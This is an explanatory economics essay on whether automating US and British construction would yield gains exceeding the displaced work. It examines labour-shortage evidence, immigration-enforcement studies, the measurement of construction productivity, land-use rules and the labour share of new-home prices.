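# Automating Construction and Industry: Do the Economic Gains Outpace the Displaced Work?

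## What is the argument, and what would have to be true for it to hold?

People still do most construction work, by hand or by operating machines, and builders in the United States and Britain say they cannot hire enough workers. Engineers are trying to automate some of this work with robots, self-driving earthmovers and design software. Economists disagree about what would happen if the engineers succeeded on a large scale. Optimists expect the machines to do jobs that builders cannot fill, speed up everything that has to wait for construction, and produce enough growth to far outweigh the lost work. Pessimists expect work to disappear faster than new work replaces it.

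Construction is a modest part of the US economy. Value added is what firms earn from sales less what they pay other firms for materials and services, and the total across all industries is roughly GDP. US construction generated about $1,341 billion of value added in 2025, according to quarterly Bureau of Economic Analysis figures republished in FRED's *Value Added by Industry* (2026). US GDP that year was close to $31 trillion, so construction's share was a little over 4 per cent. Its share of jobs is slightly larger. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts 8.27 million wage and salary jobs in construction in 2025, or 4.9 per cent of total employment, and projects another 411,000 by 2035, which would leave the share unchanged. The bureau's payroll figures for October 2026 show 8.37 million construction jobs, or 5.3 per cent of a narrower total that excludes the self-employed.

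Singapore gets a similar share of its output from construction with far more people. The industry supplied 4.0 per cent of nominal value added in 2025, according to the Economic Survey of Singapore's *Main Indicators of the Singapore Economy*. The Ministry of Manpower's *Labour Market Advance Release Fourth Quarter 2025* gives a preliminary count of 566,800 construction workers that December, or 13.8 per cent of the country's 4,118,800 workers. Manufacturing had fewer workers (494,500) but produced more than four times as much value added. The gap reflects more than skill or effort, because a factory's value added includes the return on expensive equipment, and Singapore's building sites rely heavily on migrants with work permits. Still, it gives some idea of how many workers construction can absorb where labour is cheap.

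### The five links

Put in order, the optimistic argument has five links:

1. Labour limits building. Firms would build more if they could find the workers, and land, permits, finance or materials would not stop them first.
2. Machines can supply that labour, on real sites and at a price that builders will pay.
3. More building relieves other sectors, because factories, power stations, warehouses and homes near good jobs all have to exist before anyone can use them.
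4. The relief compounds. Extra output pays for more machines and more building, and each round makes the next one easier.
5. The workers whom the machines displace find other work.

People who make the argument usually defend only one or two of its steps at a time. Joe Brusuelas, an economist at the accounting and consulting firm RSM US, starts with the shrinking workforce. In August 2026 he pointed out that the share of Americans aged 55 and over who have or want a job had fallen to 36.9 per cent, from 38.1 per cent a year earlier, and called this a "historic exit". He argued that firms would have to use technology "as a substitute for labor", CFO Dive reported. In his own commentary, Brusuelas blames immigration limits as well as retirement, and estimates that the US economy now needs only about 35,000 new jobs a month to keep labour conditions stable. *'Historic' labor market shrinkage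 highlights need for AI* (Tyson, 2026) presented his case to readers in the building trade. Brusuelas was talking about artificial intelligence across the whole economy, though, and applying his argument to construction requires the further claim that machines can do physical work such as hanging a door.

Others share the premise. Researchers at the job site Indeed project that the US labour force could shrink by nearly 6 million people by 2032, according to Fortune (2026). The Trump administration expects new technology to reduce the harm from a smaller workforce, and the Congressional Budget Office, which makes forecasts for Congress, calls AI an "offsetting factor", as Fortune (2026) reported in February. The office expects AI to leave US output only 1 per cent higher in 2036 than it would otherwise have been.

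In construction, the most prominent claims of a labour shortage come from the industry itself. The Associated General Contractors of America's *Construction Firms Add 28,000 Jobs In November, Outpacing Overall Job Growth Rates* (2025) attributes "acute labor shortages" to a shrinking pool of workers with legal permission to work. In Britain, where construction makes up 6.2 per cent of the economy, the accountants' institute ICAEW reports a warning from the industry's training board that shortages could become "a binding constraint on growth". For their argument, a labour shortage must mean that employers cannot hire the workers they want at the wage they offer. A higher wage might therefore end the shortage without any machine.

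The evidence only partly supports the exit from the labour force that Brusuelas describes. The St. Louis Fed's *What's Behind the Sharp Drop in Labor Force Participation?* (2026) traces more than half of the year's fall in overall participation to a January correction to the population estimates and the steady ageing of the population. Ageing is Brusuelas's own explanation, so only the correction counts against him. The US labour force has also grown since he spoke. It stood at 169.1 million in July 2026 and had regained about 1.6 million people by October. These figures don't undermine his long-run demographic point, but the summer of 2026 is weak evidence for it.

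The same figures can also support the opposing worry. The asset manager PIMCO notes that wage growth eased in 2026 while people of prime working age were leaving the labour force, which is odd if employers are desperate for staff. It suspects that weak demand for labour is helping to shrink the supply. It also finds it plausible that AI is partly responsible, since the drop in hiring seems concentrated among younger and more educated workers, whose jobs were the first to use AI. Most of these people don't work in construction, so the worry applies there only if machines reach building sites as quickly as software reached offices.

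The consequences depend on which link fails. If permits rather than labour limit building, machines replace workers without adding many houses, and the country gets most of the displacement with little of the gain. If the machines are not good enough, little changes for anyone. If the relief fails to compound, people still get richer, but only once and by a limited amount, whereas the boldest versions of the argument have a fully automated economy doubling in size every year. If displaced workers find no other work, the gains may still be large, but they go to other people.

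### A crew building houses

A task is a unit of work, such as laying a brick, wiring a kitchen or checking a drawing. Automation means moving a task from workers to machines or software. Suppose a builder has a crew of ten working on several plots at once. Four lay bricks, and the other six, including an electrician, do everything else. The bricklayers can finish the walls of ten houses a year and the electrician can wire twelve, so the crew completes ten. Brickwork is the bottleneck, the task that limits total output.

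Now the builder brings in a bricklaying machine that, with one operator, could build the walls of thirty houses a year. The crew completes only twelve, because that is all the electrician can wire. Wiring is now the bottleneck, so a second machine wouldn't let the crew complete any more houses.

Three of the four bricklayers are now surplus. Labour productivity, meaning output per worker or per hour, has risen by about 70 per cent, from one house per worker to about 1.7 (twelve houses, seven people). The number of houses has risen by only 20 per cent, so most of the productivity gain comes from the smaller crew.

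If three of the four bricklaying posts had instead been vacant all along, the crew would have built two or three houses a year, and the same machine would raise output to twelve without putting anyone out of work. This is the case optimists have in mind, so their argument depends heavily on whether the shortage is real. But the case is unstable, because a machine cheap enough to fill a vacancy is usually cheap enough to replace the bricklayer in the next post as well.

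The machine is a substitute for the bricklayers because it does their work, and a complement to the electrician, whose work is worth more once walls are plentiful. The elasticity of substitution measures how readily one input or task replaces another. When it is below one, the two are complements, and if one gets cheaper, its share of total spending falls. On this site the elasticity between walls and wiring is zero, because no amount of brickwork makes up for a missing circuit. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) calls tasks that hold back the rest in this way "weak links". His standard example is computing. An ordinary desk now has 100 million times as many transistors on it as in the 1970s, but the person working there is nowhere near 100 million times more productive.

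A shortage of experienced workers may also weaken the argument. Scheid (2026) reports that the wave of retirements is opening an experience gap that could make it harder for firms to use AI tools. If so, the retirements strengthen the case for machines but also remove some of the people needed to make them work.

Total factor productivity, or TFP, is the part of output growth that more labour and more capital do not explain. Take a gentler year on the site. The crew works the same hours as before, uses 10 per cent more equipment, and produces 6 per cent more housing. Suppose that 60 per cent of the income from the work goes to the workers (this is the labour share) and 40 per cent to the owners of the equipment. The usual method weights each input by its share of income:

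TFP growth = output growth − (labour share × growth in hours) − (capital share × growth in equipment)

TFP growth here is 6 − (0.6 × 0) − (0.4 × 10) = 2 per cent. Labour productivity rose by 6 per cent, but 4 points of that came from having more equipment, which somebody had to pay for. TFP growth counts only the other 2 points, which came from using labour and equipment better.

The fourth link depends a great deal on the difference between a level effect, which is a one-time rise in income, and a growth effect, which is a lasting rise in the rate at which income grows. An income of 100 that grows by 2 per cent a year reaches 181 after thirty years. With an added one-time gain of 3 per cent, it reaches 187. If it instead grows by 3 per cent a year, it reaches 243. The Congressional Budget Office's estimate for AI is a difference in level, equivalent to about a tenth of a percentage point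 of growth a year over the decade to 2036.

History gives some reason to expect automation to raise the level of income but not its long-run growth rate. US income per person has grown at about 2 per cent a year for 150 years. The Conversable Economist (2026), Timothy Taylor's blog, relays Jones's observation that electricity, the combustion engine and the computer all arrived without changing that rate. Perhaps growth would have slowed without them. Jones thinks automating intelligence could well break the pattern, but only after machines have taken over the great majority of the weak links.

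What happens to the demand for workers depends on three effects that pull against one another.

The displacement effect is the fall in demand for labour when machines take over tasks, as when a builder needs three fewer bricklayers.

The productivity effect is the rise in demand for labour when lower costs raise output and incomes. When houses get cheaper, more of them sell, so the builder hires a second electrician. Buyers also spend some of what they save on things other people make.

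The reinstatement effect is the rise in demand for labour when new tasks for people appear, such as preparing the site for a machine, watching it and repairing it.

### Three meanings of "outpace"

The claim that the gains outpace the displaced work can mean at least three things: that total income rises by more than the displaced workers lose, that as many people have jobs as before, or that the displaced workers themselves end up no worse off. People often switch between these meanings, and a hypothetical example with numbers shows how much they differ.

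Suppose machines take over the work of ten bricklayers who each earned $60,000 a year, or $600,000 in all. The machines do the same work for $350,000 a year, including operators, fuel and repairs. House buyers and building firms keep the $250,000 difference. All ten bricklayers find other jobs, in warehouses or driving vans, at $45,000 each, so together they lose $150,000 a year.

Total income is up by $100,000, assuming that wages match what people produce and that the resources used for the machines could have earned as much elsewhere. Employment has fully recovered, but each of the ten workers is $15,000 a year poorer, and will still be next year. The people who gained could cover the workers' entire loss and still have $100,000 left over, but nothing in this example requires them to.

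Total employment can stay the same even if none of the displaced workers find new jobs. This would happen if ten displaced bricklayers retired early and ten school-leavers took the new jobs.

The rise in total income also depends on what happens to the ten displaced workers. If two never work again and the other eight take the jobs at $45,000, the losses come to $240,000 and the economy is still $10,000 ahead. If three never work again, the losses reach $285,000 and the economy is $35,000 behind, even though the machine is equally productive. Reabsorption, the return of displaced workers to employment at whatever wage, therefore helps determine both whether there is a national gain and who gets it.

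## Is construction short of workers, and what does the shortage hold up?

Economists tend to distrust the word "shortage" because higher wages can fill vacancies. Suppose a builder wants ten electricians at $35 an hour and only seven apply. Offering $42 might attract three more from other employers. A builder who won't pay that has decided that the last three electricians aren't worth the money.

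This objection weakens the case for automation less than it seems to. Expensive electricians also limit building, because some projects that made sense when electricians cost $35 an hour don't at $42. The first step of the argument requires that more workers would mean more buildings, whether or not the gap is called a shortage.

Construction pay also might not rise enough to fill the vacancies, for good reasons. A typical craft worker takes 18 to 24 months to train, according to the consulting firm Deloitte. Most US states license electricians, who usually serve an apprenticeship of four or five years, so a pay rise today produces few new electricians before the job is over. Contractors who have signed a fixed-price contract can't pass the rise on to the client. Immigration limits may shut out workers who would have come for the higher pay. And a builder who pays newcomers $42 an hour will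 probably have to pay the existing seven the same, which adds $49 an hour to the wage bill. Each of the three recruits then effectively costs about $58 an hour, and the builder may prefer to turn work away.

### Vacancies, quits and layoffs

US contractors had 251,000 job openings at the end of August 2026, according to Glass Magazine's *Construction Layoffs Fall to All-Time Low in August* (2026). That was 38,000 more than a year earlier but 48,000 fewer than in July. These openings made up about 2.9 per cent of all construction posts, filled and unfilled. ABC News' *US job openings rose to 7.7 million in October* (2026) reports 7.7 million openings across the whole economy in October, or roughly 4.6 per cent of posts. By this measure, construction is less short of workers than the US economy as a whole.

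Builders also seem to fill their vacancies quickly. In October 2025, hires over the month equalled 3.8 per cent of construction employment and openings equalled 2.5 per cent, according to the trade magazine ENR. Those rates imply that a typical opening lasted about three weeks. A single month is weak evidence, though, because the openings rate fluctuates. In the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings* (2026) series, the rate was 2.3 per cent that October, 3.4 per cent in November and 2.4 per cent in February.

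Other figures suggest a tighter labour market. The construction unemployment rate was 3.6 per cent in October 2026, against 4.1 per cent for all industries, according to Contractor's *Construction Employment Dips by 3,000 in October* (2026). Autumn favours construction in this comparison, since outdoor work slows in winter. Workers usually quit when they expect to find something better, and *Nearly 200K construction workers quit in September* (Phillips, 2026) reports the most quits in more than three years, up from 136,000 a year earlier. Contractors laid off only 99,000 people in August, the fewest since the series began in December 2000, which suggests that they were keeping workers they might struggle to replace.

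*Construction's labor market turnover sped up in October* (Phillips, 2026) found that openings, hires, quits and layoffs were all higher that month than a year before. Turnover rose, but construction employment grew by less than 2 per cent between May 2024 and May 2026, according to ConstructConnect's *ICE Enforcement Cut Construction Labor Supply, NBER Paper Finds*.

Counts of job openings miss contractors who don't bid for work because they expect no applicants. Surveys can pick up some of this. Fortune (2026) reports that almost half of the firms in a 2025 survey by the Associated General Contractors of America blamed labour shortages for project delays. But a firm can have trouble hiring even when it is short of work. *Labor squeeze prompts revised construction workforce strategies* (Obando, 2026) quotes the association's chief economist, Ken Simonson, as saying that more contractors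 had cut staff than added staff over the past year, for the first time since the pandemic. Many were still competing for qualified people.

### Where the 349,000 comes from

Associated Builders and Contractors, another US trade association, estimates that the industry must attract 349,000 new workers in 2026 and 456,000 in 2027. These figures are projections rather than counts of vacancies. The association uses the past relationship between inflation-adjusted construction spending and employment to estimate that each extra $1 billion of spending creates demand for about 3,450 more workers (Roofing Contractor, 2026). It applies that ratio to a spending forecast, then adjusts for current openings, unemployment and expected retirements.

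Most of the 349,000 comes from retirements (Metal Construction News, *Construction Industry Needs 349K Workers To Meet Demand*, 2026). Every industry has to replace people who retire, so a large total doesn't show a lack of recruits. The method also leaves little room for adjustment. About 8.4 million workers produce roughly $2.2 trillion of construction a year, or 3,800 workers per $1 billion, so the model assumes that new work will need almost as many people per dollar as existing work does. Higher pay would attract some workers and higher prices would put off some customers, which would narrow the gap.

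The result also depends heavily on the spending forecast. In January 2025 the association expected the industry to need 499,000 new workers in 2026, because it assumed that lower interest rates would revive spending, according to FloorDaily's *Construction Industry Needs 439,000 New Workers in 2025* (2025). A year later it cut the figure by 30 per cent. Deloitte puts spending in August 2026 at 1.7 per cent, or about $38 billion, below the previous year's level. At 3,450 workers per $1 billion, that drop alone would remove the need for some 130,000 workers, and more after allowing for inflation.

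The Construction Industry Training Board (CITB), which supports training for the British industry, uses a similar method. According to *The Construction Workforce Outlook Explained*, CITB forecasts output, makes an assumption about productivity, and works out how many people the output would require. It then adds replacements for people who leave, mostly through retirement. The latest *Construction Workforce Outlook*, from June 2026, estimates that the industry will need 41,200 extra workers a year until 2030, or 206,000 in all. The previous edition estimated 48,000 a year. CITB expects the workforce to grow by only about 75,000 over the five years, so well over half of the recruits would replace people who leave.

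CITB also estimates that Britain would need about 110,000 extra workers a year to meet the government's targets for new homes and energy improvements, and doubts that the industry could grow that fast. Yet CITB accepts in its *UK Construction Industry Picture* (2026) that construction "does not face an overall shortage of people that could be recruited". It describes a mismatch instead. Employers want experienced recruits, but only 21 per cent of construction businesses employ apprentices, and just under half of apprentices never complete their final assessment. Employers describe 57 per cent of construction vacancies as hard to fill, the highest share of any sector.

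Part of the British shortage therefore comes from firms' choices. Each firm would rather hire a trained bricklayer than pay to train one who may leave for a competitor. If most firms avoid training for this reason, there are too few trained bricklayers to hire.

### Data centres boom while other building shrinks

The national totals for 2026 combine rapid growth in data centres with weakness elsewhere. Private construction spending on digital infrastructure, mainly data centres, reached an annual rate of $96.4 billion in September, up 90 per cent in a year, according to Deloitte. *Data Center Boom Helps Offset Softer Construction Hiring* (2026), from the home builders' association NAHB, puts the annual rise lower, at 46 per cent. Spending on factories fell by 19.2 per cent, and housing and commercial building were also weak. On Deloitte's figures, data centres still make up only about 4 per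 cent of construction spending. Total spending fell by 1.7 per cent in a year, and without data centres it would have fallen by nearly 4 per cent.

This split helps to explain why openings and layoffs could both fall in August. Anirban Basu, the chief economist of Associated Builders and Contractors, attributes both declines to weak housing and a data-centre boom that has made certain skilled trades scarce. Data centres need a great deal of wiring and cooling, and a roofer whose housing project has stopped can't install a switchboard. Demand has raised pay for this work, and Phillips (2026) writes in *How immigration enforcement will impact construction in 2026* that data-centre wages "continue to command a premium". An electrician who moves for the higher pay leaves a vacancy on another site, perhaps a hospital or a block of flats.

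The staffing firm Kelly Services also reports an acute shortage of skilled data-centre workers, although it has an interest in saying so (Kalser, 2026, *Data center employers face acute shortage of skilled workers, report finds*).

More electricians on site might not get the data centres running much sooner. Deloitte reports that the centres take two to three years to build, while the power and grid infrastructure they depend on can take four to eight. Some critical equipment takes roughly 150 weeks to arrive, so a developer who orders it when work starts may receive it about when the building is finished, and may then wait years for a grid connection. Deloitte thinks this mismatch in timing, rather than demand, may increasingly determine how fast the projects advance. Borrowing costs have also risen, and lenders have become stricter.

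For data centres, the grid looks like the main constraint, followed closely by equipment and skilled labour. When a lack of tradespeople slows the early stages of a project, equipment orders go in later too, which adds to the delay. Substations and power lines also need electricians, so a labour shortage there may cause some of the wait for the grid.

Homebuilding was weak in 2026, and many builders probably lacked buyers or affordable finance more than they lacked workers. In many cities, land-use rules also restrict what they can build.

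### What happens when the workers disappear

One way to measure how much labour limits building is to study a loss of workers unrelated to the demand for buildings. Howard, Wang and Zhang (2024), in *Cracking Down, Pricing Up*, found something close to this in Secure Communities, a US immigration programme. It automatically sent the fingerprints of people arrested by local police to the Department of Homeland Security, which checked them against its immigration records. The authorities had deported more than 300,000 people through the programme by 2013.

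The programme couldn't start everywhere at once, so it reached counties at different times between late 2008 and early 2013. The three economists compared changes in building in counties that already had the programme with those in counties in the same region that did not yet have it. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effects of fixed differences between counties and of any trend that a whole region shares.

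Official surveys don't record who is undocumented, so the economists used foreign-born people with little education as a stand-in. Two years after the launch year, the average county, with about half a million residents, had lost roughly 1,300 construction workers from this group. Over the launch year and the next three, builders in such a county took out permits for 2,578 fewer homes and completed nearly 2,000 fewer, about a normal year's worth of construction.

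By the end of that period, a new home of a given size and type cost about 18 per cent more than it otherwise would have. Existing homes first became slightly cheaper, probably because fewer people needed housing, and then became about 10 per cent more expensive.

US-born workers replaced between 21 and 63 per cent of the workers lost in lower-skilled occupations, such as labourer, roofer and carpenter. The average county also lost just over 1,300 workers in higher-skilled occupations, such as electrician, plumber and supervisor, and 73 per cent of them were US-born. Howard and colleagues suggest that the two groups complement each other, as in the crew example, so that having fewer framers meant less work for electricians.

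Pay rose less than simple wage theory predicts. Two years after the launch year, construction wages were 4.6 per cent higher relative to other local wages, and about half of that gain came from the other wages falling. Howard and colleagues find this surprising because new home prices were rising. Perhaps few people would switch to construction at any wage builders were willing to pay, or perhaps large local builders had enough power over wages to hold them down. Builders mostly responded by building less.

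The direction of these effects is more convincing than their size. The estimates for the final year compare the earliest counties to join with only 30 Southern counties that had not yet joined. Scaled up to all the counties in the workforce sample, the estimated loss is about 425,000 foreign-born construction workers. That is more than the total number of people deported under the programme, only about a tenth of whom worked in construction. Howard and colleagues reply that others changed occupation, stopped working or left the country by choice.

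It is also odd that labour would have limited homebuilding so tightly just after the housing crash, when many construction workers were unemployed. The slump could have distorted the comparison if it hit the early counties harder, but the economists found that neither earlier building growth nor the price boom before 2007 predicted when a county joined.

The larger enforcement campaign of 2025 offers a second test. Cox and East (2026), in *Labor Market Impacts of ICE Activity in Trump 2.0*, compared areas where immigration arrests jumped suddenly with areas where they did not. Among male immigrants who were probably undocumented and remained in the country, the share at work fell by 5 per cent in four sectors that rely on such workers, including construction. Construction had the largest fall of any sector, though most single-sector estimates are imprecise.

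Cox and East found no sign that employers raised wages to attract US-born replacements. US-born men with no more than a high-school education became 1.3 per cent less likely to work in the four sectors, or one losing work for every six immigrant men who did. Fortune reports that employment fell 3 per cent among US-born construction workers as a whole. The study doesn't measure how much was built, so it can't confirm the earlier result on homes.

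Researchers at Brookings, a Washington think tank, studied total employment in the 64 metropolitan areas where arrests rose most. Six months after the surge began, employment was 0.43 per cent below its expected path, or about four jobs lost for every additional arrest. Some people stayed away from work out of fear, and some firms could not operate without them. Frightened households also spent less, and replacing every missing worker with a machine would not have saved the jobs lost to that lower spending.

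## Why did building stop getting more productive, and how much of its cost is labour?

Losing workers would matter less if those who remained became more productive. Between 1947 and 2010, value added per hour rose about 16-fold in US agriculture and nearly 9-fold in manufacturing, but only about 10 per cent in construction, according to McKinsey figures quoted in *Labor Productivity in Construction* (Potter, 2025).

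In official US data, inflation-adjusted value added per construction worker was about 40 per cent lower in 2020 than in 1970, according to Goolsbee and Syverson's *The Strange and Awful Path of Productivity in the U.S. Construction Sector* (2022). Total factor productivity also fell. Yet in the 1950s and much of the 1960s, both measures grew faster in construction than in the whole economy.

Construction productivity doesn't seem to have stalled for lack of equipment. Capital per worker grew slightly faster in construction than elsewhere, and its growth didn't slow after 1970. Anyone who expects machines to transform building has to explain why half a century of extra equipment did so little to raise productivity.

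Construction productivity has been weak outside the United States too. Between 1996 and 2019, output per construction worker fell in 16 of the 29 countries with OECD data. Across all 29, it grew by an average of 0.4 per cent a year, compared with 1.6 per cent for their whole economies.

### Did productivity really fall?

Statisticians can't add up houses, bridges and offices directly, so they divide what customers spent by a price index. If spending rises by 10 per cent and the index by 6 per cent, they conclude that output grew by about 4 per cent. But if 2 points of that price rise paid for better windows and insulation, output actually grew by about 6 per cent, and the official figures understate productivity.

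The measured decline in construction productivity depends entirely on the construction price index. From 1950 to 1969, construction prices rose at almost the same rate as prices in general. After 1970 they rose 2.1 percentage points a year faster. When Goolsbee and Syverson replaced the construction index with the general one, the decline disappeared, and construction productivity grew nearly as fast as productivity in the rest of the economy.

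Materials prices, pay and profit margins explain little of why construction became so much more expensive. Materials prices rose roughly in line with general inflation, construction pay grew only 0.14 percentage points a year faster than pay elsewhere, and profit margins barely changed. Either builders were using more labour and materials for each building, or the buildings were improving in ways that the price index missed.

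Counting houses instead of dollars avoids the need for a price index. US builders of single-family houses completed 2.63 houses a year per employee in the early 1990s and 2.35 in the five years to 2020. But the houses were getting bigger, and floor area per employee rose by about 0.5 per cent a year, a quarter of the rate at which productivity grew in the whole economy.

The hours of work needed to build a given area of housing also appear to have changed little. The Bureau of Labor Statistics found that 100 square feet of housing took 85 hours of labour in 1962 and 82 in 1969. Modern estimating guides imply about 86.5 hours, according to Potter. At that rate, a house of 2,480 square feet, the average in 2020, would take more than 2,100 hours, about a year's work for one person. This is hard to reconcile with 2.35 houses per employee unless the employee count leaves out many subcontractors.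 If the share of work that builders subcontract has changed, houses per employee could be misleading.

Goolsbee and Syverson also found that builders had become less efficient at using materials. Output per unit of purchased inputs rose until the late 1960s and then declined for half a century. Purchased inputs fell from 60.5 to 48.9 per cent of the industry's revenue, while labour's share rose from 33.6 to 41.9 per cent. The change in shares is reliable, but the efficiency measure uses the disputed price index for output, so it isn't independent evidence of a decline in productivity.

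Last, they tested whether states with more productive builders went on to win a larger share of US construction, using data for every fifth year from 1972 to 2017. In most industries, efficient producers gain business from inefficient ones, which raises average productivity even if no producer improves. In construction, the more productive states tended to lose share. One possible reason is that output per worker in dollars looks high where buildings are expensive, and buildings may be expensive because the state makes it hard to build.

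In *Reexamining Lackluster Productivity Growth in Construction*, Federal Reserve economists Garcia and Molloy (2025) tried to find out how much quality the price index misses. They concentrated on the index for single-family houses, which affects nearly half of measured construction output. That index already adjusts for size, bathrooms and air conditioning, but not for countertops, insulation or workmanship.

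First they priced eight standard houses in 1987 and 2019 with a guide that contractors use for estimates. The guide let them hold many more features constant, down to the type of countertop. The cost of these houses rose by an average of 3.2 per cent a year, the same as the official index, which suggests that the index misses very little.

Next they used tax assessors' ratings and found that highly rated new houses sold for about 18 per cent more than otherwise similar ones. Even if the high-quality share of new houses had risen from zero in 1987 to 100 per cent in 2019, the index would have overstated price growth by only about 0.5 percentage points a year. Energy savings were worth about 0.2 points a year. A statistical method for estimating the effect of unobserved features gave an upper limit of 0.8 points.

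For construction as a whole, Garcia and Molloy conclude that unmeasured quality improvements lower measured productivity growth by at most 0.5 percentage points a year. Official figures show productivity falling by an average of about 1 per cent a year since 1970. If the bias were 0.5 points throughout, the true decline would be about 0.5 per cent a year, and the 40 per cent fall over fifty years would shrink to about 22 per cent.

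Elsie Peng, an economist at Goldman Sachs, allows for a larger error. She thinks that using a housing index to adjust spending on other buildings also distorts the figures. Goldman Sachs' *Why Has Productivity in the US Construction Industry Stagnated?* estimates that correcting both problems would reduce the fall in productivity between 1990 and 2024 from 1.0 per cent a year to 0.3 per cent. Mismeasurement would then account for most of the decline, but construction would still fall far behind other industries.

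ENR's *Productivity Gains Found in New Data* reports more positive results from a Bureau of Labor Statistics study, which found that labour productivity rose by 1.1 per cent a year in single-family building and 3.7 per cent a year in apartment building between 1987 and 2016. The apartment figure is hard to reconcile with the count of homes per employee, which fell slightly. Stagnation therefore looks like a safer description than collapse, and productivity has probably improved in some kinds of building.

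Individual tasks may also have become faster without making the whole house quicker to build. Garcia and Molloy cite a study by Goodrum, Haas and Glover of 200 building tasks, in which productivity rose by an average of 31 per cent between 1976 and 1998. Potter found no average improvement in a different set of 40 tasks. If Goodrum and colleagues are right, extra work must have taken up the time saved. For instance, walls now need more metal ties to withstand hurricanes, and builders put more effort into safety. If new tasks keep appearing, they could also take up the time that machines save on today's tasks.

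### How small sites could hold back technology

D'Amico, Glaeser and colleagues (2026) found in *Why Has Construction Productivity Stagnated?* that the number of homes built per US construction worker was roughly flat from 1900 to 1940, boomed until 1970 and then fell steeply. During the boom, it often grew faster than the number of cars per car worker. The two industries have since diverged. Car output rose from 4.8 vehicles per employee in 1939 to around 25 in 2020, while homebuilding productivity is close to its 1930s level, according to NBER's *The Stagnation of US Construction Productivity*.

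Builders improved that quickly for thirty years, so housebuilding can become more productive. D'Amico and colleagues blame the slowdown on land-use rules, which American local governments tightened at about the time the boom ended.

To illustrate their mechanism with made-up numbers, suppose a builder wants to put 200 houses on one site. Neighbours fight large developments harder than small ones, so the builder applies for 20 houses to improve the chance of approval. Building 200 houses a year would then take ten sites, but one manager can't supervise ten sites as well as one, so the firm settles for two sites and 40 houses.

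A better way to frame walls might cost a firm $500,000 to develop and save it $5,000 a house. A firm that builds 200 houses a year would recover the investment in six months, but one that builds 40 would need two and a half years and may well turn it down. When thousands of firms turn down such investments, the industry develops little technology.

Other kinds of regulation can make firms larger. An expensive licence, for example, keeps some firms out of the market, so the rest get more work and can spread the cost of new technology over more houses. Rules that restrict each project don't have this benefit.

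Construction firms are small. D'Amico and colleagues report that about two-fifths of workers in single-family homebuilding are in firms with fewer than five employees, compared with 2 per cent in manufacturing. The share of housing built in large projects has fallen by more than a third since the 1960s. The biggest builders then developed sites of more than 5,000 acres, while the median site in a sample bought by developers between 2013 and 2018 was seven acres.

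Larger homebuilders are also more productive. Those with at least 500 employees complete four times as many homes per employee as those with fewer than 20. Patents per employee rose together in construction and manufacturing through the 1950s, but after 1970 they declined in construction while rising sharply in manufacturing.

As the theory predicts, builders tend to be smaller and less productive where rules are stricter. When two areas' rules differ about as much as Atlanta's and San Francisco's, the average building firm's local operation takes in 12 per cent less revenue in the stricter area, and revenue per employee across all construction firms is over 5 per cent lower. Garcia and Molloy found that productivity also grew more slowly in metropolitan areas with stricter rules, especially where permits took a long time.

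This evidence doesn't prove that the rules caused the stagnation. Efficient firms tend to grow, so large firms might be productive for reasons other than their size. Large builders may also use more subcontractors, which would inflate their number of homes per employee. D'Amico and colleagues allow for such problems by assuming that half of the link between size and productivity is causal. They then estimate that homebuilders would be about 60 per cent more productive if they were as large as manufacturers. They had put the gain at 91 per cent in a February 2024 draft, so the estimate is fragile.

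A 5 per cent difference in revenue per employee also seems small beside a national decline of 40 per cent, but it probably understates the gap in physical output. Strict areas tend to have high prices, which raise revenue without any extra building.

The long series also has a weakness, because it divides the number of new homes by all construction workers, including those who build roads and offices or repair old houses. D'Amico and colleagues checked it against employment at general building contractors, but those figures are patchy before 1990. The measured hours of labour needed for 100 square feet fell by less than 4 per cent between 1962 and 1969, which doesn't fit a productivity boom very well.

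A simpler explanation for the boom may be that builders gained a great deal from one generation of machines and have not had another since. Most of the major machines on today's building sites, including bulldozers, cranes and concrete mixers, had arrived by the 1950s. According to Goldman Sachs, machinery rose from 4 to 12 per cent of construction costs between 1948 and 1968, then slipped to 10 per cent and stayed there. Prefabrication supplied about a third of new homes at its peak in the 1960s and supplies about 5 per cent now.

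Peng's estimates are consistent with both explanations. She calculates that technology has added 0.8 points a year to construction productivity since 1965, less than in other industries, and that tighter regulation has subtracted 0.7 points.

Potter thinks the problem lies largely in the nature of the work. Soil, slope and weather differ from one site to the next, and the United States has around 20,000 permitting jurisdictions. Builders complete about a million single-family houses a year, while carmakers sell some 15 million cars. Factory-built houses are bulky, so a factory can serve only customers within about a day's drive, and its houses need extra strength to survive the journey. These difficulties help to explain why builders haven't copied car factories since the post-war boom ended, but they can't explain why it ended, because they existed during the boom too.

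### What free labour would save

The National Association of Home Builders surveys its members about what goes into the price of a typical new house. *Cost of Constructing a Home* (Lynch, 2025) reports that the average price in the 2024 survey was $665,298, of which construction made up 64.4 per cent.

The survey doesn't separate labour from materials, but Potter puts each at about half of construction costs. The table applies his split after taking out local fees and design work.

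| Part of the price | Amount | Share of price |
|---|---:|---:|
| Land, ready to build on | $91,100 | 13.7% |
| Materials and components | $200,700 | 30.2% |
| Site labour | $200,700 | 30.2% |
| Permit, impact and water fees | $20,300 | 3.0% |
| Architects and engineers | $6,500 | 1.0% |
| Finance | $10,200 | 1.5% |
| Overhead, marketing and sales commission | $62,800 | 9.4% |
| Builder's profit | $73,000 | 11.0% |

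If site labour became free and every other amount stayed the same, the price would fall by about 30 per cent, to $464,600. If profit and sales commission instead stayed the same percentage of the price, the price would fall by 35 per cent.

These are generous estimates of what robots could save. The house in the survey has 2,647 square feet, so at Potter's rate it takes about 2,290 hours of labour. Site labour at $200,700 then comes to $88 an hour, much more than most tradespeople earn. These expensive houses may take longer to build, which would explain part of the difference. Much of the rest probably covers subcontractors' insurance, vehicles, supervision and profit, and a firm that hires out robots would have similar costs. If workers cost $50 an hour in wages and benefits, eliminating that entire cost would save about $115,000, or only 17 per cent of the price.

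Automating one trade would save much less. Framing, including the roof, is the largest item in the survey at $49,800. If half of that is labour, eliminating the labour cost would take less than 4 per cent off the price of a house. Eliminating the entire cost of painting would save only 1.7 per cent. A large fall in price would require machines that could do the work of most trades.

The survey is a rough guide. Only 41 builders gave usable answers, and small firms, which tend to build expensive houses, carry as much weight as large ones. The average price was about $150,000 above the Census Bureau's latest annual figure. Land also made up an unusually small share of the price in this sample, compared with an average of 20.4 per cent in the association's surveys since 2002.

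The association claims that regulation makes up 26.4 per cent of the price of a new house. This is much higher than the table's 3 per cent for fees because *Government Regulation in the Price of a New Home* (Lynch, 2026) includes costs that the table counts as land, labour and materials. Changes to building codes over the past ten years account for 8.1 per cent of the price, and land that developers must give up or leave unbuilt accounts for 2.7 per cent. The association lobbies against some of these rules, and its total leaves out what buyers gain from a safer or better insulated house.

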